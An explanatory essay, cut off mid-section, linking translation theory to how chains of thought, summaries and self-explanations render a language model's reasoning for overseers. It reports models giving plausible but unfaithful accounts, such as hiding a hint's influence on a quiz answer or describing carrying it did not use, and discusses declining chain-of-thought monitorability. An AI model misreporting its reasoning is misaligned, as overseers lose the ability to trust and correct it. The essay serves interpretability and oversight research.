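# Fluent or Faithful Renderings of Model Reasoning for Human Overseers

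## What does an overseer see when a model shows its reasoning?

A rendering is an account of what an AI model did, put into words for a human reader. Overseers, the people who judge, correct or approve what a model does, depend on renderings because the underlying process is close to unreadable. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, produces text through arithmetic on very long lists of numbers. Overseers almost never look at those numbers. They read a rendering instead, which can be a pleasure to read and still misreport what happened. Translators have long argued over a similar problem. They use the term domestication when a foreign book reads as if it had been written in the reader's language, and foreignization when the reader keeps noticing that it was written in another one.

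### Tokens, activations and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It writes them one at a time, choosing each by running the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, called activations, does arithmetic on them and passes on new lists. Training fixes the rules of the arithmetic in advance, but the activations differ for every text and every position within it.

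*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how one such list of numbers changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, a fixed multiplication turns it into a score for every token the model could write next. The main computation happens in the layers between, and none of it is in words.

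A model reads each token it has written before it produces the next one, so it can use its own output as scratch paper. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can use to work the answer out. A trace is the full text of one particular chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a documentation page for developers, the tokens in a trace help a model plan and inspect alternatives before it responds. The model still computes activations in a pass through its layers to produce each of these tokens, and it can do a good deal within a single pass without writing any of it down.

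### Four kinds of rendering

The chain of thought is a rendering of the model's reasoning, though an awkward one, since the model may not be writing for a reader. The model that writes the answer also writes the trace, using its activations at each step to process the request and what it has already written. The trace is the only kind of rendering that can contribute to the reasoning it reports, but people may still be unable to read it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents that put plain-language "translations" beside excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. The paper also cites OpenAI's disclosure that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that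 of earlier models.

Many users see only a summary of the trace, which a second model may have written. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and many models return no reasoning text by default. An older version of the documentation specifies that the summary is written by a different model from the one the developer called. Such a summarizer has access to the trace but not the activations, so it can only guess at whatever the trace left out.

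An overseer can also ask the model to explain an answer it has already given. The answer is then part of the text the model is reading, so the model can fit its explanation to that answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that explanations given on request are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision. One likely reason is that models cannot describe much of that computation. *Verbalizable Representations* presents evidence that models can report on a small, privileged set of their internal representations but cannot put a much larger volume of processing into words.

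The remaining kind of rendering comes from a verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the two copies the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. Because the verbalizer works from activations, its text can mention things that appear nowhere in the trace, but it can also include false details. In one case Anthropic published, the description attributed a phrase about wearing a white jacket to a source text that did not contain it.

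### Fluent, legible, plausible, faithful

People tend to praise all of these texts with the same word, "clear", which hides at least four different qualities.

Fluency is how smoothly a rendering reads in the reader's own language. Legibility is whether the reader can follow it, whether or not it is true. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) scores legibility from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for a trace that is easy to follow throughout. To test their automatic grader, the researchers deliberately degraded good traces, in one case by replacing the words with random, nonsensical ones while keeping the grammar intact. The result is somewhat fluent but not legible. Traces degraded in this and other ways scored between 0 and 50 percent of the maximum, while the originals had scored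 close to 100 percent. A trace can also be legible without being fluent. A reader can easily follow "6+9=15, put 5, carry 1, 3+5+1=9, so 95", though it is hardly prose.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the other two qualities. It defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Legible traces aren't always plausible. A trace that tries one wrong approach after another can get the top legibility score on the DeepMind scale and convince nobody. A trace can be faithful without being legible. Emmons and colleagues also converted traces into Base64, which encodes ordinary text as a string of characters that people can't read. The conversion loses no information, so a faithful trace remains faithful.

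People worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives the example of a medical quiz question about which of four things raises the risk of cancer. A hint points the model to "fish", which is wrong. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since legal consequences depend on it. They also point out that it is easy to build a system that produces such explanations. A text generator trained on explanations written by people and attached to a model that makes decisions will learn to sound like a person explaining,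 but nothing in that training ties its output to how the model decided.

Jacovi and Goldberg think even a careful reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so people who rate explanations are rating plausibility. Emmons and colleagues accept a version of the same limit. They measure legibility partly because nobody can measure faithfulness directly, since nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. All five models they tested scored above 97 percent for legibility. These scores suggest that model reasoning was readable in 2025, but they don't show whether it was faithful.

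Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so no useful explanation is perfectly faithful. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Answering it requires evidence about the model's process that does not come from the explanation itself. Such evidence is rare, but researchers have it for a small addition problem.

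### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Part of the paper examines how the model adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer without a chain of thought.

To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model instead uses two paths through its layers. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. (These labels are the researchers' approximations, so they do not quite add up.) The other uses only the final digits. The model has memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, much as people memorize their addition tables. The two results then combine to give 95, the number ending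 in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model, in a conversation, for the sum and a brief account of how it got there. It answered 95 and said it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced the computation behind "95" in that conversation, they found the same set of features as before, so the mismatch between the model's account and its computation does not come from comparing two different calculations.

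The model's reply does very well on three of the four qualities. It is fluent, anyone who has been to primary school can follow it, and it is convincing, partly because the method it describes does give 95, but it is not faithful. A more faithful reply would be something like "the total is around 92 and has to end in 5, so 95", which is just as short, though a teacher would probably mark it down.

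Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model may describe a method it did not use because it learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating its training text, in which people who explain addition talk about carrying. It learned to do arithmetic by having to predict the right number, and no text showed it how to do that within its own layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives the same explanation but qualifies it with "may".

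An overseer who wants to know which other sums the model is likely to get wrong, and how, learns nothing from the reply and may well be misled by it. The reply may be harmless, or even preferable, for an overseer who only wants to know whether 95 is right, because they can check the schoolbook steps.

All this depends on the internal paths the researchers found being real. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. To see what the arithmetic features respond to, the team ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. They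 then built an attribution graph, which shows which features raise or lower the activity of others on the way to the answer, kept only the strongest connections, and grouped related features by hand.

A map of a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in the bare sum, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 plus 9, as one would expect if separate paths supply the two digits. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which fits no such neat pattern. The researchers also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in quite different contexts, including an academic citation where the model had to predict the publication year from the journal's volume number, 36, and the year before its founding, 1959. When they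 replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

That is good evidence that the two paths exist and drive the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published examples come from the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model leaves gaps, which the graphs record as errors that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between positions in the text, without explaining them. Something like carrying could in principle happen in the part the researchers cannot see, so the evidence does not establish that the model never carries. Even if it does, its reply would still be unfaithful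 because it leaves out the two paths that demonstrably matter.

Other models may add differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) examined LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a given piece of information in the activations, and found that they could detect carries. This does not prove that the model uses the carries to reach its answer, but the schoolbook reply might be more accurate for that model than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same sentence can be more faithful from one model than from another, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording.

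What should a rendering do when the readable account differs from the model's actual process? For the sum of 36 and 59, it could give the familiar method. It could give the estimate and the final digit, which are closer to what happened but look odd. Or it could give the familiar method and mark where the model did something else.

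## What have translators argued about fluent and faithful versions?

Translators face a similar choice whenever the sentence that reads best in the new language strays from the original. They have argued about it since antiquity, often to defend a translation that someone had attacked. They rename the two sides every few decades, but the names matter less than what each side thinks the reader loses.

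### Jerome and sense for sense

In 395 Jerome, the main translator of the standard Latin Bible, had to answer a charge that he had falsified a letter in translation. Bishop Epiphanius had written the letter in Greek to rebuke Bishop John of Jerusalem, and people all over Palestine wanted copies. Eusebius of Cremona, who lived in Jerome's monastery and knew no Greek, asked for a Latin version with the argument simplified. Jerome dictated one quickly, noted the contents of each section in the margin, and asked Eusebius to keep it private. Eighteen months later someone stole it from Eusebius's desk, and Jerome's enemies searched it for mistakes. They complained that he had put "dear friend" for "honourable sir" and, worse, had left out "most reverend pope", a title that bishops outside Rome still used.

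In *To Pammachius on the Best Method of Translating*, Jerome defends translating "sense for sense and not word for word". He argues that languages differ in their idioms, metaphors and word order, so a translation that follows the words sounds uncouth and often obscures the meaning. He suggests that anyone who doubts this should put Homer into Latin word for word and see the most eloquent of poets become barely articulate. He cites Cicero, who said he had translated Greek speeches as an orator would, giving the reader equal value rather than a word for every word. Jerome makes an exception for scripture, where he thinks even the word order is a mystery, but he then spends much of the letter showing that the evangelists themselves quoted scripture loosely.

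A reader without the original can't tell a change of idiom from a change of substance. Jerome dismissed the missing title as a trifle, but his modern editor notes that he was known to be very bitter toward John, so the omission may well have looked deliberate. Eusebius could not have noticed it, deliberate or not. The principle also did little to separate good translations from bad ones. Rufinus, whom Jerome suspected of being behind the attack, later published a version of the theologian Origen that Jerome considered misleading, and cited this same letter to justify it.

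### Schleiermacher's two paths

Friedrich Schleiermacher, a theologian who also translated Plato, gave the debate its most quoted formula in his June 1813 Berlin lecture, *On the Different Methods of Translating*. He said a translator can leave the writer alone as far as possible and move the reader toward him, or leave the reader alone as far as possible and move the writer. Moving the writer means making a Roman author speak as he would have spoken had he been a German addressing Germans. Moving the reader means giving Germans the impression the Latin makes on a cultivated German, who enjoys the work but never quite forgets that it is foreign. Schleiermacher thought a translator had to choose one method and keep to it, because if the two were mixed, author and reader would probably miss each other.

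He preferred to move the reader toward the author because people form their concepts in and through the language they grow up with. Asking how Tacitus would have written in German therefore means asking about someone who never existed and who would have had different thoughts. The difficulty is greatest in philosophy, because each language has its own system of concepts and the parts of one system don't match the parts of another. A translator who wants a Greek philosopher to sound like a native German must either pad the text with explanations or replace the philosopher's system with the German one, and after that nothing limits how much else changes. In comedy, the translator finds customs and jokes that have no local equivalent and has to cut them or make up new ones. The reader then keeps switching between the author's wit and the translator's.

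Schleiermacher admits that the method he prefers has drawbacks. The translator has to write prose that is visibly shaped by another language, and accept looking clumsy to people who know how well he can write. Readers have to make an effort, which they will do only in a country that already has a taste for foreign books. Even then they lose some of the author's coherence, because words that share a root in Greek may have unrelated equivalents in German. He asks translators at least to translate important terms consistently, so that one word in the original doesn't become several.

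He also noticed that the obvious way to make a translation sound foreign is to follow the original's phrasing closely, which is also what a bad schoolboy translation does. A masterly version and a hopeless one can therefore seem strange to the reader in much the same way.

Schleiermacher meant all this to apply only to scholarship and the arts. He left business dealings to interpreters because he thought visible objects and external facts largely fix what the words mean there.

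### Homer and Pushkin

Francis Newman, a professor of Latin in London, followed something like Schleiermacher's preference in his 1856 translation of the *Iliad*. He wanted to keep every peculiarity of the original, taking more care with the more foreign ones. He argued that Homer's Greek had already sounded antiquated to classical Athenians, so smooth modern English would misrepresent it. He used a ballad-like meter and old words that needed a glossary.

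Matthew Arnold, then Professor of Poetry at Oxford, attacked Newman's translation in *On Translating Homer* (1861). Arnold considered Homer rapid, plain and noble, and he found Newman's version odd in its words and ignoble in its manner. He ridiculed a line in which Helen calls herself "a mischief-working vixen". The phrase is odd enough to seem literal, but the Greek refers to a dog, not a fox.

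The two men also disagreed about who was entitled to judge a translation. Arnold held that nobody can know how Homer affected the ancient Greeks, so a translator should ask scholars who know Greek and have a feeling for poetry whether the translation affects them as the original does. Newman replied that scholars could judge questions of learning, but that the educated public should judge questions of taste, whether or not they knew Greek. Both were partly right, since readers without Greek can judge well whether an English poem is enjoyable but cannot tell whether it resembles Homer. Jacovi and Goldberg ran into the same difficulty with people who rate a model's explanations.

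Vladimir Nabokov took literalism further than Newman had. His English version of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* appeared in 1964 in four volumes, mostly commentary. He gave up the rhymes because a translator who preserves them has to keep adding things Pushkin did not write. In his foreword, he says he was prepared to sacrifice elegance, clarity, good taste and even grammar for literal meaning.

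The poem's opening line shows what Nabokov was objecting to. Word for word, the Russian is roughly "My uncle of most honest principles", which Nabokov translates as "My uncle has most honest principles". Charles Johnston's rhymed translation of 1977 has "high ideals inspire him", to rhyme with "admire him" two lines later. James Falen's rhymed version of 1990 makes the uncle a "man of firm convictions", to rhyme with "afflictions". All three are respectable English, but each gives the uncle a slightly different character, since a man can have firm convictions without being honest. The Russian phrase is also a joke, because it echoes a fable Ivan Krylov had published a few years earlier about a donkey with the most honest principles.

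Nabokov preserves the words that carry the joke, though an English reader still needs a note to catch the reference to the donkey. Johnston and Falen lose those words but keep the lightness of the verse, and Nabokov's line has very little of it. In a 1965 review of Nabokov's translation, the critic Edmund Wilson complained about vocabulary such as "rememorating" and "producement". Nabokov's readers learn in detail what Pushkin's words mean but have to trust that the poem is quick and funny.

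### Nida and the same effect

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators around the world, published *Toward a Science of Translating* in 1964, the same year as Nabokov's *Onegin*. He distinguished two kinds of equivalence. A translator who aims at formal equivalence matches the form and content of the message as closely as possible, down to grammar and consistent wording. One who aims at dynamic equivalence tries to give new readers the same relation to the message that the original readers had, and succeeds if the translation has the same effect on them.

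One of Nida's examples comes from Paul's letter to the Romans. In the King James Version, Paul tells the congregation to greet one another with "an holy kiss". J. B. Phillips's modern English version has "a hearty handshake", which Nida thought quite natural. Paul was recommending a customary greeting, and a modern congregation told to kiss one another would take him to mean something much more unusual.

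Phillips's readers understand the instruction at once, but they don't learn that early Christians greeted each other with a kiss, and they have no reason to suspect they have missed anything. Schleiermacher had described this approach a century and a half earlier, calling it imitation and not counting it as translation. An imitator, as he put it, keeps the reaction the same and sacrifices the identity of the work.

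Arnold's objection applies here too, since nobody can ask the Romans how Paul's letter struck them. Translators who aim at the same effect must first decide what that effect was. They may decide well and draw on a good deal of scholarship, but their readers see only the handshake in the translation, not the reasoning behind it.

### Venuti's argument against fluency

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator from Italian, made this kind of hidden decision central to the debate and introduced the terms domestication and foreignization. Munday (2016), in a standard textbook, points out that the terms cover which books to translate as well as how to translate them, and that Venuti traces both practices to Schleiermacher's lecture.

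In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Venuti argues that translators make a text fluent by using current, standard English and smooth syntax, and by settling on a precise meaning. With no peculiarities of language, the text seems to be the original rather than a translation, which Venuti calls the illusion of transparency. Readers contribute to the illusion by reading translations for their meaning and treating odd wording as a defect.

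The illusion hides how the translation was made, beginning with the translator's own intervention. The translator picked one reading of each ambiguous passage and may have decided that the strangeness of others did not matter. Readers can't see these choices in smooth prose, so they credit the author with the translator's interpretation. Venuti accepts that translators have to interpret, but he objects to an arrangement in which they do it so well that nobody notices.

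The English versions of Schleiermacher's own lecture let us compare fluent and faithful translation. In its famous formula, the translator leaves the writer "alone" in Waltraud Bartscht's version and "in peace" in the wording given by Translationista's *Friedrich Schleiermacher* (2011), but this difference matters little. A more interesting difference comes in a later passage, where Schleiermacher warns translators who want to keep a foreign tone that they must observe "die feinste Linie". Bartscht translates this as "the finest line", while André Lefevere has "the most delicate balance", which is at least as natural in English.

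In *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, Pym (1995) argues that the image of a balance changes Schleiermacher's thought. A balance involves weighing one thing against another, whereas people either stay on one side of a line or cross it. Pym reads the whole lecture, given while Prussia was at war with Napoleon, as being about which side people belong on. He makes a similar point about "Entsagungen", Schleiermacher's word for what translators have to accept. Lefevere translates it as "sacrifices", but Pym prefers "renunciations" because a sacrifice is a loss on a balance sheet, while a renunciation is a moral decision to leave something alone.

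Pym may be reading a lot into two nouns. But readers who have only Lefevere's English can't debate this, because they see a reasonable man weighing drawbacks and have no reason to reread the sentence. Comparing translations would help with the line but not with the sacrifices, because Bartscht also uses "sacrifices."

Venuti proposes that translators resist fluency. They can choose books that don't fit what English-speaking readers expect from a given country, and they can use archaisms, dialect or other nonstandard English to remind readers that they are reading a translation. This makes the book harder to read and probably reduces its audience. Pym remarks that Venuti offers no sales figures to show that such translations change anything, and doesn't answer the suspicion that translations have less influence the harder they are to read.

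### How good is the case?

Venuti's main evidence for the dominance of fluency is a set of reviews of 14 translated works of fiction, from Camus in 1946 to Ismail Kadare in 2005. The reviewers praise translations as "crisp", "elegant" or "fluid", condemn them as "wooden" or "clunky", and seldom discuss accuracy. Venuti also cites a 2001 advertisement for a new translation of *Anna Karenina*. It left out the translators' names and quoted a reviewer who said the book read so naturally that one forgot it was a translation.

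The sample is small, and Venuti chose it himself. One of his 14 reviewers does complain that a translation is inaccurate. From another, Anthony Burgess, Venuti quotes only the remark that the title *In Praise of the Stepmother* is "not quite idiomatic". In the original review, Burgess also objected to the title's meaning, because he thought the definite article turned a warm and living woman into a monument.

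*Beyond the translator's invisibility* (Freeth, 2024) collects the standard objections to Venuti. Critics have said that his history has no consistent method, that he picks his cases selectively, and that he forces a wide range of practices into two categories. Pym calls himself a fan in his review, *Venuti's Visibility*, but according to Freeth he was also the first to point out there that Venuti's "Anglophone" world consists of Britain and the United States. Pym found that Brazilian reviewers praised fluency just as warmly, so the habit may have little to do with English. Freeth thinks the idea of the translator's invisibility has lasted partly because translators still go unmentioned. In 2023, for example, the British Museum used Yilin Wang's translations of the poet Qiu Jin in an exhibition without credit or permission.

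The last step of Venuti's argument is the weakest because he offers no experiment on readers. Reviews can show that critics like fluent prose, and missing credits can show that publishers overlook translators, but neither shows that readers of a fluent translation believe they are getting the original, or that they would judge it more carefully if it were rougher.

Other critics object to the two categories themselves. Pym lists many such pairs, from Cicero's interpreter and orator to Nida's formal and dynamic equivalence, and observes that most modern theorists accept a sliding scale between the poles but still think in pairs. This habit leaves out the translator, who works between the two languages and may not belong wholly to either. Pym also cites Armin Paul Frank's complaint that Schleiermacher's lecture lists no features for recognizing either method and refers to no actual translation.

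In *Translation and Political Engagement* (2000), Maria Tymoczko similarly complained that Venuti never defines foreignization precisely enough for others to identify examples with confidence. In *Foreignisation and resistance*, Myskja (2013) weighs her criticisms and those of three other scholars, and concludes that foreignization is hard to identify and its effects are hard to predict.

Venuti himself concedes that the translator constructs the "foreign" in a foreignizing translation, using materials from the reader's own language that readers there will find unusual. The foreign effect therefore gives no direct access to the source. For example, a translator working into English may create it with Victorian slang, which the original did not contain.

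One of his own examples shows that a translation can sound strange without being accurate. He treats Ezra Pound's 1911 version of the Old English poem *The Seafarer* as a foreignizing translation because its heavy alliteration and compound words imitate the original. In one passage, the Old English promises that a good man's praise will live "mid englum", among the angels. Pound has "'mid the English". Scholars still disagree about whether the change was deliberate, but a reader who knows no Old English can't tell that anything changed, because the line sounds as ancient as those around it.

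Theorists who favor literal translation make mistakes too. Antoine Berman, who drew up a well-known list of the ways translators deform a text, translated Schleiermacher's lecture into French. At one point Schleiermacher mentions readers who receive a translation in their own mother tongue. Berman's French, as Pym notes, changes this to the translator's mother tongue, which alters the question Schleiermacher was asking. The mistake was easy to find because Berman's edition printed the German on the facing page.

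Neither rough nor fluent wording is evidence that a translation is accurate. Rough wording may usefully make readers more cautious, but they can't tell from it which words to doubt.

### Purpose and loyalty

Some theorists think there is no one right method. Hans Vermeer, a German scholar, proposed in the late 1970s that translators should decide how to translate by asking what the translation is for. His approach is called skopos theory, from the Greek word for aim. Vermeer and Katharina Reiss developed it into a general theory in 1984. They treat the original as an offer of information, from which the translator takes what the purpose requires. The translation has to make sense to its readers in their situation. It should also be recognizably related to the original, but how closely depends on the purpose, and this requirement ranks below serving the purpose and making sense to readers.

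From this point of view, whether Jerome's translation was adequate depended on its use. He made it quickly for one friend who wanted to follow an argument, and "dear friend" was good enough for that. His enemies then used the same text, unchanged, as evidence of how one bishop had addressed another, and for that purpose the titles mattered a great deal.

Skopos theory explains why a court and a theater might reasonably want different translations of the same play. It is less helpful when the purpose itself is bad. If a client wants a version that makes the author look foolish, a translator who supplies it has apparently met the theory's standard. Readers are also in a weak position, since they seldom see the translator's instructions.

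Christiane Nord, who worked in the same tradition, added a duty of loyalty to deal with this. She distinguishes loyalty from fidelity, which is a relation between two texts. Translators owe loyalty to people: the author, the readers and whoever commissioned the work. They may depart from the original as far as the purpose demands, but they should not contradict the author's intentions or deceive their readers. If readers assume that a free translation is close, the translator ought to tell them it isn't. By this standard Phillips could keep his handshake, so long as his readers knew that his translation was free.

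Loyalty is hard to apply because authors may be dead, different readers may expect different things, and a client may want something that neither author nor readers would accept. Under Nord's rule, translators know whom they have to answer to, but they still have to work out what to say.

### Overt and covert translation

Juliane House, another German scholar, thought that relying on purpose alone gave translators too much freedom. She kept the original as the standard and, in work first published in 1977, distinguished overt from covert translation according to the kind of text being translated.

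Some texts belong to a particular audience and occasion, such as a wartime speech by Winston Churchill, one of House's examples. A German reader can't become one of the people Churchill was addressing, and a translator who pretended otherwise would produce something absurd. An overt translation therefore makes clear that it is a translation of words meant for somebody else, and the reader can study how the speech worked.

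Other texts, such as a tourist brochure or a company's letter to its shareholders, have no such ties. They are meant to do the same job for German readers as for English ones, and neither group cares which version came first. For these texts House recommends a covert translation, which reads like an original. The translator applies what she calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to how readers in the other culture expect to receive such information. An investor who reads the letter in German wants to know about the company and gains nothing from noticing English habits of politeness.

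House's covert translation is more or less what Venuti attacks, but she defends it only for certain texts, and only if the cultural filter rests on evidence about how the two groups of readers differ. If translators adjust the text on a hunch or a stereotype of Germans, she calls the result a covert version rather than a translation. A shareholder reading the German letter could not tell a covert translation from a covert version, because both would read like letters originally written in German.

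## Can a computation be translated at all?

A shareholder who distrusts the German translation of an English letter can ask someone who reads both languages to compare the two. This works because somebody meant something by the English letter and plenty of people know both languages. A language model's computation consists of activations, which nobody wrote in order to say anything and nobody reads as a language. A famous philosophical argument makes the difficulty look worse, because it holds that even translators between human languages have less to be faithful to than they think.

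### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She then asks "Gavagai?" on many occasions, with and without rabbits, and notes when people agree. (She also has to guess which of their words means yes, partly by repeating people's own remarks to them and seeing how they respond.)

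Quine's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only evidence for what words mean is how people are disposed to respond in observable circumstances. They learned the language from such evidence, so meaning contains nothing beyond what it can reveal.
2. This evidence can show that two whole sentences match. People agree to "Gavagai" in the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit".
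3. It can't show what the word "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points to one of these points to the others.
4. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate the questions too.

Suppose the translator touches the rabbit's ear and then its foot, asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one, and is told yes. "Gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part", because the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". With enough adjustments of this kind, she can keep a very strange dictionary consistent with everything anyone says or would say. Quine concludes that rival dictionaries can fit all the evidence and still contradict each other, and that no fact makes one of them right. Bilinguals can't settle which is right,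 because two of them could speak both languages identically and still pair the sentences differently.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* collects the main objections. Noam Chomsky pointed out that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because even all the physical facts about the world would leave us free to choose between dictionaries. John Searle and others objected that a speaker surely knows whether she means rabbits or rabbit parts. Quine never denied that people translate successfully in practice by assuming that strangers talk about rabbits rather than rabbit parts.

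Searle's objection doesn't help much with a language model, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's own account of how it did addition did not match its computation. The argument's first premise is a better one to challenge. Quine thought that looking inside the speaker's head would be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he wanted to know the usage a community shares, not one person's wiring. But an overseer does want to know about the wiring, and researchers with access to a model can read every activation and change any of them to see what happens.

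### Many accounts of one network

Even full access to a network doesn't guarantee a single account of its computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible subnetwork, and they found many that could do the task alone. For each of these, they also found several ways to interpret its neurons as steps in a logical procedure, all consistent with the activations.

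The usual reply is that an account of a mechanism has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the mechanism, as well as activations and answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts being causal and falsifiable among the defining features of mechanistic explanations, which describe a network's internal workings.

Addition shows how an intervention can distinguish between two accounts of a model's method. Researchers could take a model that is adding 36 and 59 and replace its internal result for "6 plus 9" with the one for "1 plus 2". A model using the schoolbook method would then write 3, carry nothing, add 3 and 5, and answer 83. A model that combines a final digit with an estimate near 92 would answer 93. Both methods give 95 without the intervention, so researchers need it to tell them apart. Some interventions would not distinguish the two methods. When the Anthropic researchers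 suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, but a model that carried could have given the same answer, since 9 plus 9 also carries a 1.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a general version of this test, called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm and an alignment, which matches each of the algorithm's variables to a set of activations and specifies which activation patterns represent which values. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output.

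Some of Quine's indeterminacy remains after this test, but it is mostly harmless. One researcher may describe a feature as responding to numbers that end in 9, and another as responding to numbers that leave a remainder of 9 when divided by ten. No intervention could distinguish between these descriptions, and an overseer can use the shorter one without losing anything. A rendering can therefore be faithful to the causes of an answer even if nobody can settle what the activations really mean.

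Other rival accounts are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues also ran causal tests of two candidate algorithms on their tiny network and found that each matched perfectly in several places. They suggest that researchers could accept more than one explanation and ask only that each predict the network's behavior or help people control it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use an alignment as complicated as they like. In one experiment, they tested untrained language models with random settings on a task that involves working out who received something in a sentence. The models matched an algorithm for the task perfectly even though they couldn't do the task, so the match must have come from the alignment.

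The difficulty goes away if researchers allow only simple alignments, such as those that take weighted sums of activations, but then they are assuming that networks store information in that form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored differently. They also found that simpler alignments sufficed as training went on, which is some reason to trust a match that needs only a simple alignment. Quine's linguist similarly relies on a sensible assumption of her own, that a short word probably refers to a whole rabbit.

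### Notes for the next pass

A trace is already in English, but *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that its appearance misleads readers about what it is for. The paper describes a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helped in the next interval, such as partial results, abbreviations or private symbols, and would do some of the work without writing it down. An observer who read the board as an explanation could easily misunderstand how the person solved the problem.

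A language model works under much the same constraint, because only the text so far carries over from one pass through its layers to the next. (Models usually store some earlier activations to save time, but they could recompute these from the text.) Levy and colleagues therefore call the trace a state, meaning the information a process needs to continue. Unlike a log, a state doesn't have to describe the steps already taken.

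Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the results, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that computes 42 this way needs the five numbers before it, but the list alone doesn't show a reader the multiplication or addition. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still report 42.

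Someone who reads a trace as prose can wrongly assume that it records all the work or that its words have their usual meanings. The sentence "I need to reconsider this approach" might accompany a change of approach or serve some other function in the computation. In House's terms, a trace is a text meant for somebody else, though here the recipient is another pass through the same model. An interface hides this when it presents the trace as an explanation written for the user.

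The Catalan programs prove that a text can carry a computation to the right answer without explaining it. They don't prove that language models write in code. Levy and colleagues suggest that models might not, because they learn from huge amounts of ordinary prose and so may be inclined to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. But if developers want the same trace to both compute and explain, the notes that are most useful for the model's next pass may not be the clearest to a person.

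### Matching a listener's beliefs

If a message matters for its effect on the recipient, a translator could look for a phrase that has the same effect. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried this in *Translating Neuralese* with pairs of AI agents that had learned to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers, a code they called neuralese. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their destinations without colliding.

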